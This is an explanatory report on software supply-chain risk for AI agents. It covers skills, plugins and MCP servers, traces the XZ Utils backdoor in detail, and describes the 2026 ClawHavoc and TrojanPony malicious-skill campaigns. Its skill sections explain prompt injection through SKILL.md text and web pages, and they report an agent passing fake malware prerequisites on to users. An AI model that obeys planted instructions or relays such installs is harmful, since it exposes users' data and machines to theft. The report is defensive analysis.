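# Software supply-chain risk for AI agents: provenance, review, revocation and the lessons of the XZ Utils backdoor

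## What an AI agent loads from other people

A software supply chain is the series of people, tools and services that a program passes through between its author and the computer that runs it. Most software has a long supply chain because programmers build on packages of code that strangers wrote and continue to change. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account, often without a person approving each step. Agents have made the chain longer because users extend them with add-ons from public catalogues and do not know most of the people who write those add-ons.

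Each add-on is a dependency. Its author may be malicious from the start or just careless, or an attacker may take over an honest author's account. A contributor may also spend years earning trust and then abuse it, as happened with the compression library XZ Utils in 2024. The number of add-ons has grown quickly. The AI company Anthropic introduced one kind, the skill, in October 2025. A year later, authors had published 1 million skills and users had installed them nearly 280 million times, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026).

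### The parts, in one travel booking

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon. The agent can search the web and fill in forms, but it has no instructions on how to compare fares or which tickets to avoid, so the user installs a travel skill that a stranger wrote.

A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference material. The travel skill's file might contain instructions to prefer refundable tickets and to run a small script that looks up fares for a city. According to Agent Skills, the website of the skill format, an agent loads only the name and description of each skill at startup. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instruction file into its context, the text the model is working from at that moment. It then follows the instructions, running scripts or opening other files if the task requires them.

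The skill might also rely on an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, for example to look up an airline's free seats. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a server adds new tools, while a skill adds a written workflow, according to Claude Code Docs' *Tools reference*.

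For the hotels, the agent might use a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions and tools that takes on part of the main agent's task. According to *Subagents 入門* (Jasper, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to Anthropic's course on subagents, a subagent in Claude Code starts with a fresh context that holds little more than its standing instructions and a task description written by the main agent. It sends back a summary, and the rest of its conversation disappears. This keeps the main agent's context short but also makes it hard for the user to see how the subagent reached its answer, which is a problem if a stranger wrote the subagent's instructions.

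A plugin is an installable bundle that can contain skills, subagents, server settings and hooks. Hooks are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of every session. In this report, a component is any skill, plugin, subagent definition, MCP server or code package that an agent loads.

A maintainer is a person with the right to change and release a component, who may not be its original author. A registry, or marketplace, is a public catalogue from which users install components. On skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel, users install a skill with one command that names the owner and the repository (Vercel, *The Agent Skills Directory*). Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, collected all the skills on another registry, ClawHub, in March 2026 and found 48,682 by 17,130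 authors. That is fewer than three skills per author, so a user who installs ten is probably relying on several different people. Some companies keep private catalogues instead. At Brainlabs, for example, employees submit skills and a person reviews each one before it reaches the company's agents (Jones, *Agent Skills*).

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. In the travel example, the text could be in the skill's instruction file, or on a hotel's web page that the agent reads while using a legitimate skill.

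### Two open formats

Skills and plugins can move between competing products because the products' makers have agreed on common formats. Anthropic published the Agent Skills format as an open standard in December 2025. On 22 October 2026 it gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. More than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format by then, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

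The format requires only a name, a description and some instructions. In his blog post *Agent Skills*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". That looseness helps to explain the format's fast adoption, but it also left security largely to others. When Anthropic gave the standard away, both versioned releases of the specification and security guidance for people who write and install skills were still on a proposed roadmap.

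Agent Plugins 1.0 is a standard format for bundles, as Agent Skills is for single folders. The code-hosting company GitHub published it on 6 August 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor. A plugin is a folder with an identifying file (plugin.json), a place for skills and a file of MCP server settings (mcp.json). According to its website, Agent Plugins, the standard leaves distribution, installation and permissions to each client, the program in which the agent runs.

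The shared part of the format covers only skills and MCP servers. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), custom agents, commands and hooks for its Copilot products go into a separate folder that other clients ignore. A plugin can therefore behave differently in two products, and someone who tests it in one may never see the hooks that the other will run. GitHub lets business customers block particular plugins or restrict installation to approved marketplaces, but these settings don't apply when someone installs the plugin in another company's product.

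### From the author to the action

Several steps lie between the stranger writing the travel skill and money leaving the user's account, and the user relies on somebody at each one.

| Step | What happens to the travel skill | Whom the user trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A stranger writes the instructions and the fare script, perhaps using other people's code packages | The author, and the authors of those packages |
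| Repository | The files sit in an online project, where maintainers accept changes | Every maintainer, and the security of every maintainer's account |
| Release | A maintainer or an automatic build process publishes a version | Anyone who can start a release, and the operator of the build service |
| Registry | The catalogue lists the skill under its name and description | The registry's operator, to point to the right files and take down bad ones |
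| Installation | The user runs the install command | The user's own judgement, and the maker of the client that fetches the files |
| Context | The agent matches the request to the description and reads SKILL.md | The developer of the model, whose training affects which instructions the agent will follow |
| Action | The agent runs the script, fills in the form and pays | The model's developer again, and whoever wrote the web pages and emails that the agent reads on the way |

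Real installations often skip the separate release that someone could inspect. In an August 2026 guide to securing Claude Code plugins, the software company Red Hat pointed out that a user who reruns the install command gets the current contents of the repository's default branch. One malicious change there reaches everyone who installs after it. The operator of an MCP server can also change what the server returns without touching the plugin's repository, so the people who review changes there won't see it.

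Users also end up trusting a chain of components they never see. A skill may call a command, which calls a script, which calls an MCP server. As Red Hat notes, the user doesn't approve each of these separately, but consents once, at installation.

### How a component differs from a code package

Anyone who has installed a package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, would recognize much of this path. It differs in three ways, each of which weakens a habit programmers have relied on.

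Plain-language instructions can do harm without any code. Li and colleagues found executable code in 44.3% of the skills on ClawHub. The remaining 27,000 or so contained only text, so a tool that scans for malicious code has nothing to examine in them. But once the agent has read SKILL.md, the text becomes part of the model's instructions. A sentence in the travel skill that tells the agent to attach the traveller's passport scan to every fare request could leak personal data just as spyware does. This attack is less reliable than malicious code, which a computer runs as written, because a model may decline to follow the sentence. The sentence is also much harder to spot among two hundred lines of sensible advice about luggage.

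The component usually inherits the user's full access. In the plugins that Red Hat examined, nothing ran in a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach), and hooks started at the beginning of each session, before the user typed anything. The difference from an ordinary code library is partly one of degree, since a library on a programmer's laptop can often read whatever the programmer can. But an agent that books travel needs a logged-in browser, a mailbox and a payment card to be useful, so what a thief would want is already within reach. Clients offer some limits. Claude Code, for example, lets users set which tools the agent may use and when it must ask first. How much protection this gives depends on the settings and on how closely people read the requests they approve.

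An agent decides when and how to call a component, whereas a programmer who uses a code package writes each call and can test it before anyone depends on it. The agent picks a skill by matching the task to a description that the skill's author wrote, so the author influences when the skill runs. By default, the agent can start a skill on its own, though Claude Code Docs' *Extend Claude with skills* describes a setting that prevents this.

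The agent also completes the commands that skills provide, and Li and colleagues illustrate the risk with a travel skill of their own. The skill's instruction file contains a command with a blank for the city. The agent fills in the blank from the user's request or from something it has read, the client runs the command with the user's privileges, and the output goes back into the agent's context. Suppose an attacker controls only one web page and hides a command in its destination field. When the agent copies that field into the blank, the user's computer may execute the hidden command, even though the skill's author is honest. An ordinary coding mistake in the skill can make the attack worse, but the attack can succeed without one if the agent's own command line interprets the hidden text before the skill starts.

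### How small risks add up

An agent can hold many components at once. A skill's full instructions load only when a task needs them, so a large collection uses few resources until then. Each new publisher adds a little risk, and the total can be larger than expected.

Take a user whose components come from 40 publishers, and suppose that each publisher has a 0.5% chance of suffering a compromise in a given year. The 0.5% is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that the publishers' fortunes are independent of one another. The chance that a single publisher gets through the year safely is 0.995. The chance that all 40 do is 0.995 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one compromise is what remains:

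1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

The chance of at least one compromise is about 18% in one year and, on the same assumptions, about 45% over three. Cutting the list to 20 publishers lowers the yearly chance to a little under 10%. These figures matter because one compromise may be enough, since a single bad component with the user's full access can read the same files as 40 of them.

Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions, because publishers share registries, build services and code packages. In the extreme case, all 40 depend on one build service, and an attacker can reach them only through it. If that service has the same 0.5% chance of compromise, the user has a 0.5% chance of being affected in a year, but a compromise affects all 40 publishers' components at once. The average number of compromised publishers per year is 0.2 in both this case and the independent one. Real collections fall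 between the two, with compromises in fewer than 18% of years but more publishers compromised, on average, in each of those years.

### Three questions about a component

The main defences are provenance, review and revocation. Provenance is checkable evidence of who made a component, from which source and by which build process. Review is any examination of a component's safety before someone trusts it, whether by a person, a scanner or a trial run. Revocation means withdrawing trust from a component, publisher, key or credential.

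Answering one question doesn't answer the others. For example, the travel skill may steal passports even if its author can prove that he wrote it.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A publisher uses a secret key to create a signature for a file, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A pin is a record that fixes a component to one exact version, usually by its hash, so the travel skill a user read in March is still the one the agent loads in June.

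## The XZ Utils backdoor: how trust was won and used

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use its code library, liblzma. Debian and Ubuntu are distributions, versions of the Linux operating system that volunteers or companies assemble from thousands of separate projects. For years one unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils in his spare time. In February 2024 a second maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of a server. By then Jia Tan had been doing useful work on the project for more than two years.

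An authorized maintainer made the backdoored release, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody stole a password or forged a signature. A check on who made the release would have correctly shown that it came from an authorized maintainer, but it would not have protected users.

### Winning the maintainer's trust

On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent the XZ mailing list a small patch, or proposed change, that added a settings file for text editors. More patches followed. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Russ Cox, who led the development of the Go programming language, considers them harmless even in hindsight. Collin accepted the first change under Jia Tan's email address in February 2022.

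An early change that the same account made to another project, libarchive, looks worse. In November 2021 the account replaced a function for printing text with a less safe one, and libarchive's maintainers accepted the change without noticing the problem. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, could not establish whether the change was related to XZ.

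The complaints began in April 2022, when somebody called Jigar Kumar wrote to the mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches had not gone in, although Collin had accepted four others. In May, somebody called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologized for being slow and said that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role. Kumar's next emails were harsher. On 7 June he wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens then said he was sorry about the mental health issues but "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

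Kumar and Ens were probably not real people. According to Cox's timeline, the journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the addresses behind these emails appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked databases, and their owners never wrote to the list again. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) counted eight new people on the mailing list between February and December 2022, compared with 29 who had been active before. Six of the eight were active only in that period. This evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has traced the accounts to a person.

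The effect of the emails is also uncertain. Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the worst of them arrived, so the campaign may have hurried a decision he was already inclined to make. The emails attracted no suspicion because real users send similar ones. In *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Jonathan Corbet (2024) noted that criticizing a volunteer for slow replies is not uncommon among free-software users.

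### From helper to publisher

Collin handed over the project in small steps. In November 2022 he replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that reached both him and Jia Tan. On 30 December Jia Tan put a batch of changes straight into the repository, which shows that the account had commit access by then. In January 2023 Collin built his last release before the attack. Jia Tan built version 5.4.2 on 18 March, the account's first release in Cox's timeline.

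Przymus and Durieux give a slightly different order. They date Jia Tan's first release to 13 December 2022 and say that Jia Tan created the project's GitHub organization, whereas Cox writes that Jia Tan joined it in October. Whether Jia Tan created or joined the organization matters because the owner of a GitHub organization decides who else can change its projects.

Most of Jia Tan's work was routine. Przymus and Durieux classified the lines Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. Few people read a corrected manual page closely, but the correction still counts towards a contributor's record. Jia Tan also announced releases, answered users' questions and reviewed other people's patches competently.

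Jia Tan also became a contact for people reporting problems with XZ. The bug-report form listed Jia Tan's address, and from March 2023 so did the contact details at OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests important free software with huge numbers of malformed inputs. Collin approved the OSS-Fuzz change. In January 2024 the project's website moved to GitHub, under Jia Tan's control. Corbet adds that Jia Tan rewrote the project's security policy in a way that would have limited how widely people disclosed any flaw they found. After these changes, anyone who noticed something wrong with XZ would probably tell the attacker first, though a new maintainer might make most of the same changes for ordinary reasons.

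The technical groundwork began in June 2023, when a newcomer called Hans Jansen sent two patches that made XZ slightly faster. They used a feature called ifunc, which lets a library run a little code while a program is starting to choose the fastest version of a function for that computer. Collin merged the patches and reworked the second. The backdoor later depended on being able to run code that early. It is uncertain whether Jansen was part of the plot. The performance gain was real, but the name appears online only in connection with XZ, and someone using it returned in 2024 to promote the backdoored version.

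In July 2023, Jia Tan asked Google's OSS-Fuzz project to turn off ifunc in its test builds of XZ. The request was hard to refuse because OSS-Fuzz could not test code that used ifunc. A bot labelled requests as ready to merge if they came from a listed contact with a history of contributions. Jia Tan met both conditions, and a person approved the request soon afterwards. Lins and colleagues treat this as trust carrying over from one project to another, since Google's staff relied on a status that Collin had granted.

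### How the backdoor worked

The attacker divided the backdoor between two places. The larger part, which was compiled code, sat inside two binary files in the repository's test folder. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for testing, and long before Jia Tan arrived, the folder's description said that many of them were handmade. Nobody can tell by reading such a file whether it is a genuine test file. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, pointed out that none of the project's tests in version 5.6.0 used the new files.

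The files did nothing on their own. A build script had to unpack the hidden code and add it to liblzma when somebody compiled the library. Jia Tan left that script out of the repository and put it only in the release archive, the packed copy of the source code that distributions download. Programmers who compared the two would have found the script among several extra files, because projects that use the same old build system normally add generated scripts to the archive and keep them out of the repository, as Cox explains in *The xz attack shell script*. The malicious script was an altered version of a common one.

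The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that lets administrators log in to a Linux server remotely. OpenSSH, the project that makes sshd, doesn't use liblzma, XZ's compression library. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified sshd to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. The modified sshd loaded a systemd library, which loaded liblzma. This brought XZ's code into the login service of these distributions, though neither XZ nor OpenSSH had planned it. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not made the modification, so the backdoor could not reach their login services, even where they shipped the same version of XZ.

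While sshd was starting, the backdoor used the ifunc mechanism to redirect a function that checks the cryptographic signature in a login attempt, so the backdoor's code processed each such attempt first. If the attempt carried a hidden command with the right signature, the server ran the command before anyone had logged in, with the highest privileges on the machine. Otherwise the login went ahead as usual. Przymus and Durieux also list the ability to log in with any password. In an early analysis that Alexander Patrakov (2024) reposted to a security mailing list, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda described only command execution.

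The backdoor contained a public key and ran only commands signed with the matching secret key, which the attacker presumably still has. According to Valsorda, each signature also covered the identity of the server, so somebody who recorded the attacker's message to one machine could not reuse it on another. Requiring a signature kept other people from using the backdoor, which made it more valuable to the attacker. It also made the backdoor harder to find, because a researcher who probes an infected server over the network without the secret key gets the same response as from a healthy one.

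### Five weeks in circulation

Jia Tan added the test files on 23 February 2024 and released version 5.6.0 the next day. On 26 February, Debian added that version to its unstable branch, where developers try out new software. A day later, Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora developer to get it into Fedora 40.

On 29 February a programmer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies. The systemd developers accepted the change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, sshd would no longer have loaded the backdoor. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested that the attacker had foreseen the change and rushed. This is possible because systemd developers had mentioned the idea in late January, although the proposal came five days after the backdoor's release. Cox, in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain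 Security* (2025), calls the theory "pure speculation". Przymus and Durieux instead attribute the timing to the approaching release dates of Red Hat's and Debian's stable versions.

Mistakes in the code were a more immediate problem for the attacker. On 4 March people testing Red Hat's distributions started seeing errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The errors pointed to where the backdoor started. On 8 March Jia Tan committed an apparent fix, which Cox reads as a distraction. Jia Tan made the real repair a day later by replacing the two test files, saying that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed the same day. On 25 March Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to upgrade to it. Several unknown accounts supported the request, and Debian upgraded on 27 March.

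Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, had meanwhile noticed that logins on his Debian machines used too much processor time. When he tried to log in under a name that didn't exist, the refusal took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay came from the backdoor's slow search through memory for the function it was meant to redirect. Freund also remembered some odd Valgrind errors. He traced the delay to liblzma, suspected at first that someone had tampered with Debian's own package, and then found that the fault came from XZ itself. The code was hard to analyze because it stayed inactive in some of the conditions under which a programmer would examine it. In his report, Freund stressed that he was not a security researcher.

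Freund told Debian and a private list of distributors on 28 March and published his findings the next day, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. Debian immediately went back to an older version. By then, the backdoored versions had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, as well as openSUSE Tumbleweed, Kali Linux and Arch Linux, according to TechTarget's *XZ backdoor discovery reveals Linux supply chain attack*. They had not reached Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Amazon Linux or Ubuntu's stable releases, which run far more servers.

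### Why the checks passed

Several people and programs examined some part of this work before it reached users.

| Check | What there was to see | Why the attack got through |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer identity | A name, some email addresses and a long record of useful work | Nobody asked for proof of a real person, and the record was genuine |
| Code review | Binary test files and a reasonable speed improvement | The files were unreadable and of a familiar kind, and the script that unpacked them was not in the repository |
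| Signature on the release | A valid signature from Jia Tan | Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases and made the malicious archives personally |
| Automated testing | OSS-Fuzz results without ifunc, and later some Valgrind errors | Jia Tan had obtained the exclusion from OSS-Fuzz and had a plausible explanation for the errors |
| Distribution packaging | A new version from the official source, with a maintainer urging its adoption | Packagers were used to building from release archives with extra files in them |

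The signatures later let users tell the two maintainers' releases apart. In his statement *xz backdoor*, Collin (2024) wrote that Jia Tan had signed every archive that Jia Tan made, and that anything with Collin's signature was Collin's own work. Hashes had given some protection earlier, because Debian's packaging system records the expected hash of each source archive. The attacker therefore could not quietly replace an old version of XZ and had to publish a new one, which users received when they asked for the latest version.

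Review caught some things but failed in places where two people were involved. In late February Jia Tan put a tiny syntax error in a test program that the build used to detect Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting what a program can do. The error made every computer appear to lack the feature. The repository lists Collin as the committer of that change. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error, though somebody could have forged the entry. Collin had also handled Jansen's ifunc patches. A rule requiring a second maintainer to approve every change would have sent these changes to Collin, who let them through.

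Inspecting a sample would not have been enough either. Przymus and Durieux found eight malicious commits, the same number that Collin gives. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), the free-software developer Alejandro Colomar counted 690 commits authored by Jia Tan. On those figures, a reviewer who read 50 of the 690 at random would have had about a 55% chance of missing all eight. A reviewer who did find the right commit would have seen a binary file with a believable name.

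Packaging was the last chance to compare the archive with the repository. This check was weak in Debian because, as Corbet wrote on the day of the disclosure, the project had no dedicated maintainer for XZ, only people with other duties who updated it occasionally. Someone questioned the upgrade when it was discussed, but the request to upgrade came from an apparent contributor to XZ, which probably reassured the others.

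### What is known about the attacker

The public record shows what the Jia Tan account did and when. It also shows that whoever was behind the account had considerable skill and patience and understood how distributions build their packages. According to Collin, Jia Tan had access to what the project kept on GitHub, but never to the main tukaani.org website or the repositories Collin hosted there. Collin moved the project back to that site afterwards.

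Almost everything else is conjecture, including the number of people involved. Fortune (2024) reported two weeks after the discovery that a state had probably sponsored the operation and that nobody knew who was behind the name. Corbet also thought a state was likely responsible, because the work had taken years and considerable resources, but he called this speculation. Cox estimates that two years of a competent engineer's time would cost under a million dollars, and developing the backdoor perhaps another million. A well-funded criminal group could also pay that, and access to most of the world's Linux servers might be worth billions.

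Some analysts tried to infer the attacker's location from the time zones recorded in the commits. Colomar counted 676 of the 690 with the time zone of China and several of its neighbours, and 14 with zones two or three hours ahead of Greenwich. The 14 fitted a country that changes its clocks in summer, so Colomar ruled out Russia and suspected Israel. The security researcher known as the Grugq suspected Russia's foreign-intelligence service, the SVR. A commit records whatever time zone its author's computer is set to, so an attacker can choose it. Somebody who had kept up a false identity for two years may well have thought of this, and the 14 exceptions could be slips or planted clues.

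Colomar also found two time stamps from June 2023 that were recorded about an hour and a half apart, in time zones five hours apart. Nobody could have travelled that far in that time, so he inferred that at least two people shared the account. But one person changing a computer's time zone setting would have produced the same time stamps.

The attacker's purpose is also unknown. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* notes that nobody has seen a command sent through the backdoor, and Przymus and Durieux found no sign that anyone had used it. But successful use would have left little evidence. Corbet worried that the backdoored versions had run on the computers of distribution maintainers, who would be excellent targets for a further attack. Because of that possibility, Debian stopped its build machines on 30 March and reinstalled them.

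### Similar approaches to other projects

On 15 April 2024, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation warned that the XZ Utils backdoor might not be an isolated case. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) reported that the OpenJS Foundation had intercepted a credible attempt to take over one of its projects. Its council had received a series of similarly worded emails under different names. Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Leaders Warn of XZ Utils-Like Takeover Attempts* reported that the senders asked for an urgent update to a popular JavaScript project to fix critical vulnerabilities, which they did not describe, and asked to be made maintainers. The foundation refused.

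The OpenJS team saw the same pattern in two other JavaScript projects that it did not host, and it told their leaders and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The alert lists warning signs, such as friendly but persistent approaches from near-strangers and requests from unknown people for maintainer rights.

Neither foundation linked these emails to Jia Tan. They may have come from other attackers, or from clumsy people who wanted a prestigious title. They were much cruder than the XZ campaign, because the senders asked for control before doing any work. But a cruder method can succeed. In 2018 an attacker got control of the npm package event-stream by asking its tired author whether he wanted someone to take over, then used it to steal bitcoin.

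### The dispute over the lessons

Many of the first proposals concerned the gap between the repository and the release archive. Arch Linux began building XZ from the repository on the day Freund reported the backdoor, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change two days later. Lins and colleagues wanted other distributions to do the same, or hosting sites to encourage archives made by an automatic process that anyone can inspect. To see how common the gap was, they also examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet servers depend on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates directly from the repository. The researchers could not trace the source of nine, and the rest came from separately made archives or other channels.

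Building from the repository would have stopped the attack in the form it took, because the repository never contained the script. Jia Tan could still have added the script there, but hiding it would have been harder, since every contributor could have seen it and there would have been a permanent record of who added it. Reproducible builds, which let other people confirm that a program matches its source code, also need to start from the repository, because a faithful build from the malicious archive produces the malicious library every time.

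Another group of proposals addresses Collin's workload. Cox argues that underfunding enabled the attack as much as any technical detail did, and that a relatively small investment in XZ could have prevented it. A paid maintainer has time to review patches and is less exposed to complaints from strangers about delays. Lins and colleagues add that a financially secure maintainer is more expensive to bribe. These are good reasons to pay the maintainers of widely used software, but payment might not have stopped this attack. Corbet objects that "even paid and unstressed maintainers are happy to welcome help from outsiders". With funding, Collin might have noticed more, but he might also have hired Jia Tan, whose help was good.

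Lins and colleagues also discuss whether projects should verify who their maintainers are. Debian already does this to some extent, because its developers meet in person and check one another's documents before accepting a new member's signing key. That check would be difficult to pass with an invented identity, but not for a real person working for an intelligence service. Requiring verification would also drive away contributors who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as people who write privacy software under hostile governments.

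The security researcher Michał Zalewski argued in a post that weekend, *OSS backdoors: the folly of the easy fix*, that no simple measure will stop a well-funded adversary. Corbet thought that the attacker would have picked another route if the one through liblzma had not been available. Omkhar Arasaratnam, who then ran the OpenSSF, told TechTarget that no perfect set of tools and practices would have prevented this kind of attack.

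This argument is convincing against claims that all such attacks can be prevented, but it is a weaker reason to do nothing. A measure that adds a year of work or forces an attacker into the open will deter some attackers, even if a rich and determined one carries on. One precaution did work completely in this case. Distributions that had left sshd unmodified were safe from the known attack, whatever their developers thought of Jia Tan, because they had kept an unnecessary compression library out of a login service. The systemd developers were about to give the other distributions the same protection for much the same reason.

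People also disagreed about what the discovery proved. Some saw it as evidence of a strength of open development, since an outsider could trace a slow login to the responsible line of code, while others thought a disaster had been avoided by luck. Corbet accepted both views. Freund could investigate because the source code and tools were available to him, but he became suspicious only because the attacker's code was slow. Cox wrote that if people found the first major attack of this kind by accident within weeks, they were either extremely lucky or had missed others.

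Later academic work has looked for ways to depend less on accidents. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes catalogues in which several parties review each module, test it in a sandbox and monitor its contributors' behaviour. That would end the reliance on one maintainer, but it assumes that the reviewers are independent people, and the XZ attacker seems to have been able to supply extra people when needed. Sandbox testing could also miss a backdoor that acts only for one key and stays inactive when examined.

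*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) uses XZ as its example for combining social and technical warning signs, such as pressure on a maintainer followed by a newcomer's rapid promotion. But honest volunteers produce the same signs. If one new maintainer in 10,000 were an attacker, and a detector flagged 90% of attackers and only 1% of honest people, it would probably catch the one attacker among 10,000 new maintainers, but about 100 honest volunteers would also be flagged and investigated. These figures are invented and generous to the detector. Przymus and Durieux find that, even in retrospect, most of Jia Tan's behaviour in the XZ project is hard to tell from that of an enthusiastic contributor.

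They also expect the method to require less effort in future. Much of Jia Tan's record consisted of translations, spelling corrections and fixes for compiler warnings, and the account seems to have used automatic tools for many of them. Language models can now do that work and write the friendly emails. In Cox's estimate, the two years of legitimate work took about as much effort as the backdoor, so automating it would remove a large part of the total effort and let one attacker seek the trust of many projects at once. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that contributors don't earn trust for a machine's work. That would require contributors to disclose which tools they had used.

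## Malicious and careless skills: how they do harm and how common they are

The XZ attacker worked for more than two years to get the backdoor into a release. A malicious skill takes much less preparation. Until early 2026, anyone with a new GitHub account could publish one on ClawHub, the OpenClaw registry, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw Supply Chain Attack*. OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot, then Moltbot) is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and chat apps.

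Two campaigns from 2026 show how such an attack works. Around the start of February, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, worked with an OpenClaw agent to check all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The second campaign, TrojanPony, began in July and targeted people who used Claude Code and other coding agents on Windows. The security company AIR reported it on 26 November.

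### How a malicious skill reaches its users

The ClawHavoc attackers disguised their skills as tools that ClawHub's users were likely to search for. Koi counted more than a hundred cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 skills for updating software. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, so a user could install one by mistyping the tool's name. Most names in the campaign were a plain description followed by a few random characters, which let the attackers use the same disguise dozens of times.

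TrojanPony's author copied real skills. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the fakes included "improved" versions of popular skills such as ponytail and andrej-karpathy-skills, and that they worked like the originals apart from the malware. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an even closer copy in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Its author added three lines to a 484-line skill for making presentations. Those lines told the agent to run a "backup" script, which sent the user's files to an outside server.

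Users often judge a skill by its stars, which people give to GitHub projects to show approval. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) reports that five of the TrojanPony repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and that the researchers suspected someone had inflated the number. AIR has also tested how widely a skill can spread by using another project's popularity. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the company built a harmless fake skill, submitted it to a marketplace repository that already had about 36,000 stars, and advertised it on Instagram. By AIR's count, the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts.

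Agents sometimes find malicious repositories through their own searches. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes an operation called FakeGit with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. These appeared over 600 times in public registries and catalogues. When Island tested Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT, all three found malicious repositories without being given a link. An agent may mistake the attacker's description for ordinary documentation and pass the installation instructions on to the user. The user then never sees the search results, where an unfamiliar author or an odd address might have stood out.

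### From the instruction file to the theft

The ClawHavoc attack depended on users following the "Prerequisites" section in a skill's SKILL.md, since installing the skill did no harm in itself. The section claimed that the skill needed a helper program. Windows users were supposed to download an archive, and Mac users to copy a script into the command line. The archive had a password, so automatic virus scanners could not inspect its contents. On Macs the supposed helper was Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and documents.

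The agent made this old trick more convincing. According to the security company Trend Micro, the agent read the instruction file and presented the fake requirement to the user as a normal part of setup. A dialogue box then asked for the computer's password. Someone who would distrust this request from an unknown website might well accept it from an assistant they use every day.

In one test of this attack, GPT-4o told users to install the fake program, while Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the malicious intent and refused, according to VPNCentral's *Malicious OpenClaw Skills Deploy Atomic macOS Stealer Through Fake Driver Prompts*.

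A fake prerequisite is also hard to spot because careless authors write similar instructions. In their study of unintended flaws on ClawHub, Li and colleagues estimated that 910 of the 48,682 skills contained a risky installation instruction in SKILL.md, such as to download a script and run it immediately. A user or an agent who has followed several of these without trouble has little reason to stop at the next one.

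TrojanPony didn't need the user to install anything further. Each fake came with a renamed copy of the updater for Notepad++, a popular text editor. The updater was genuine and had a valid signature, but when it started, it loaded a malicious file that the attacker had put in the same folder. Checking the updater's signature would have revealed nothing wrong, because the signature didn't cover that file.

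According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), one fake Claude skill started the updater during installation, and another started it every time the user ran the skill's main function. The malicious file set Microsoft's built-in virus scanner to ignore certain folders and then installed a trojan called MopsStealer. The trojan survived restarts and downloaded further parts, including one that stole passwords and keys.

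Stolen keys can then help spread the malware. TrojanPony's operator used a stolen GitHub access token to add the malicious files to 20 repositories belonging to a real developer, one of which had 3,300 stars. The operator also added an automatic job that sent the projects' stored secrets to a chat account. Checking the developer's identity would have falsely reassured a user, because the developer was real but someone else had added the files.

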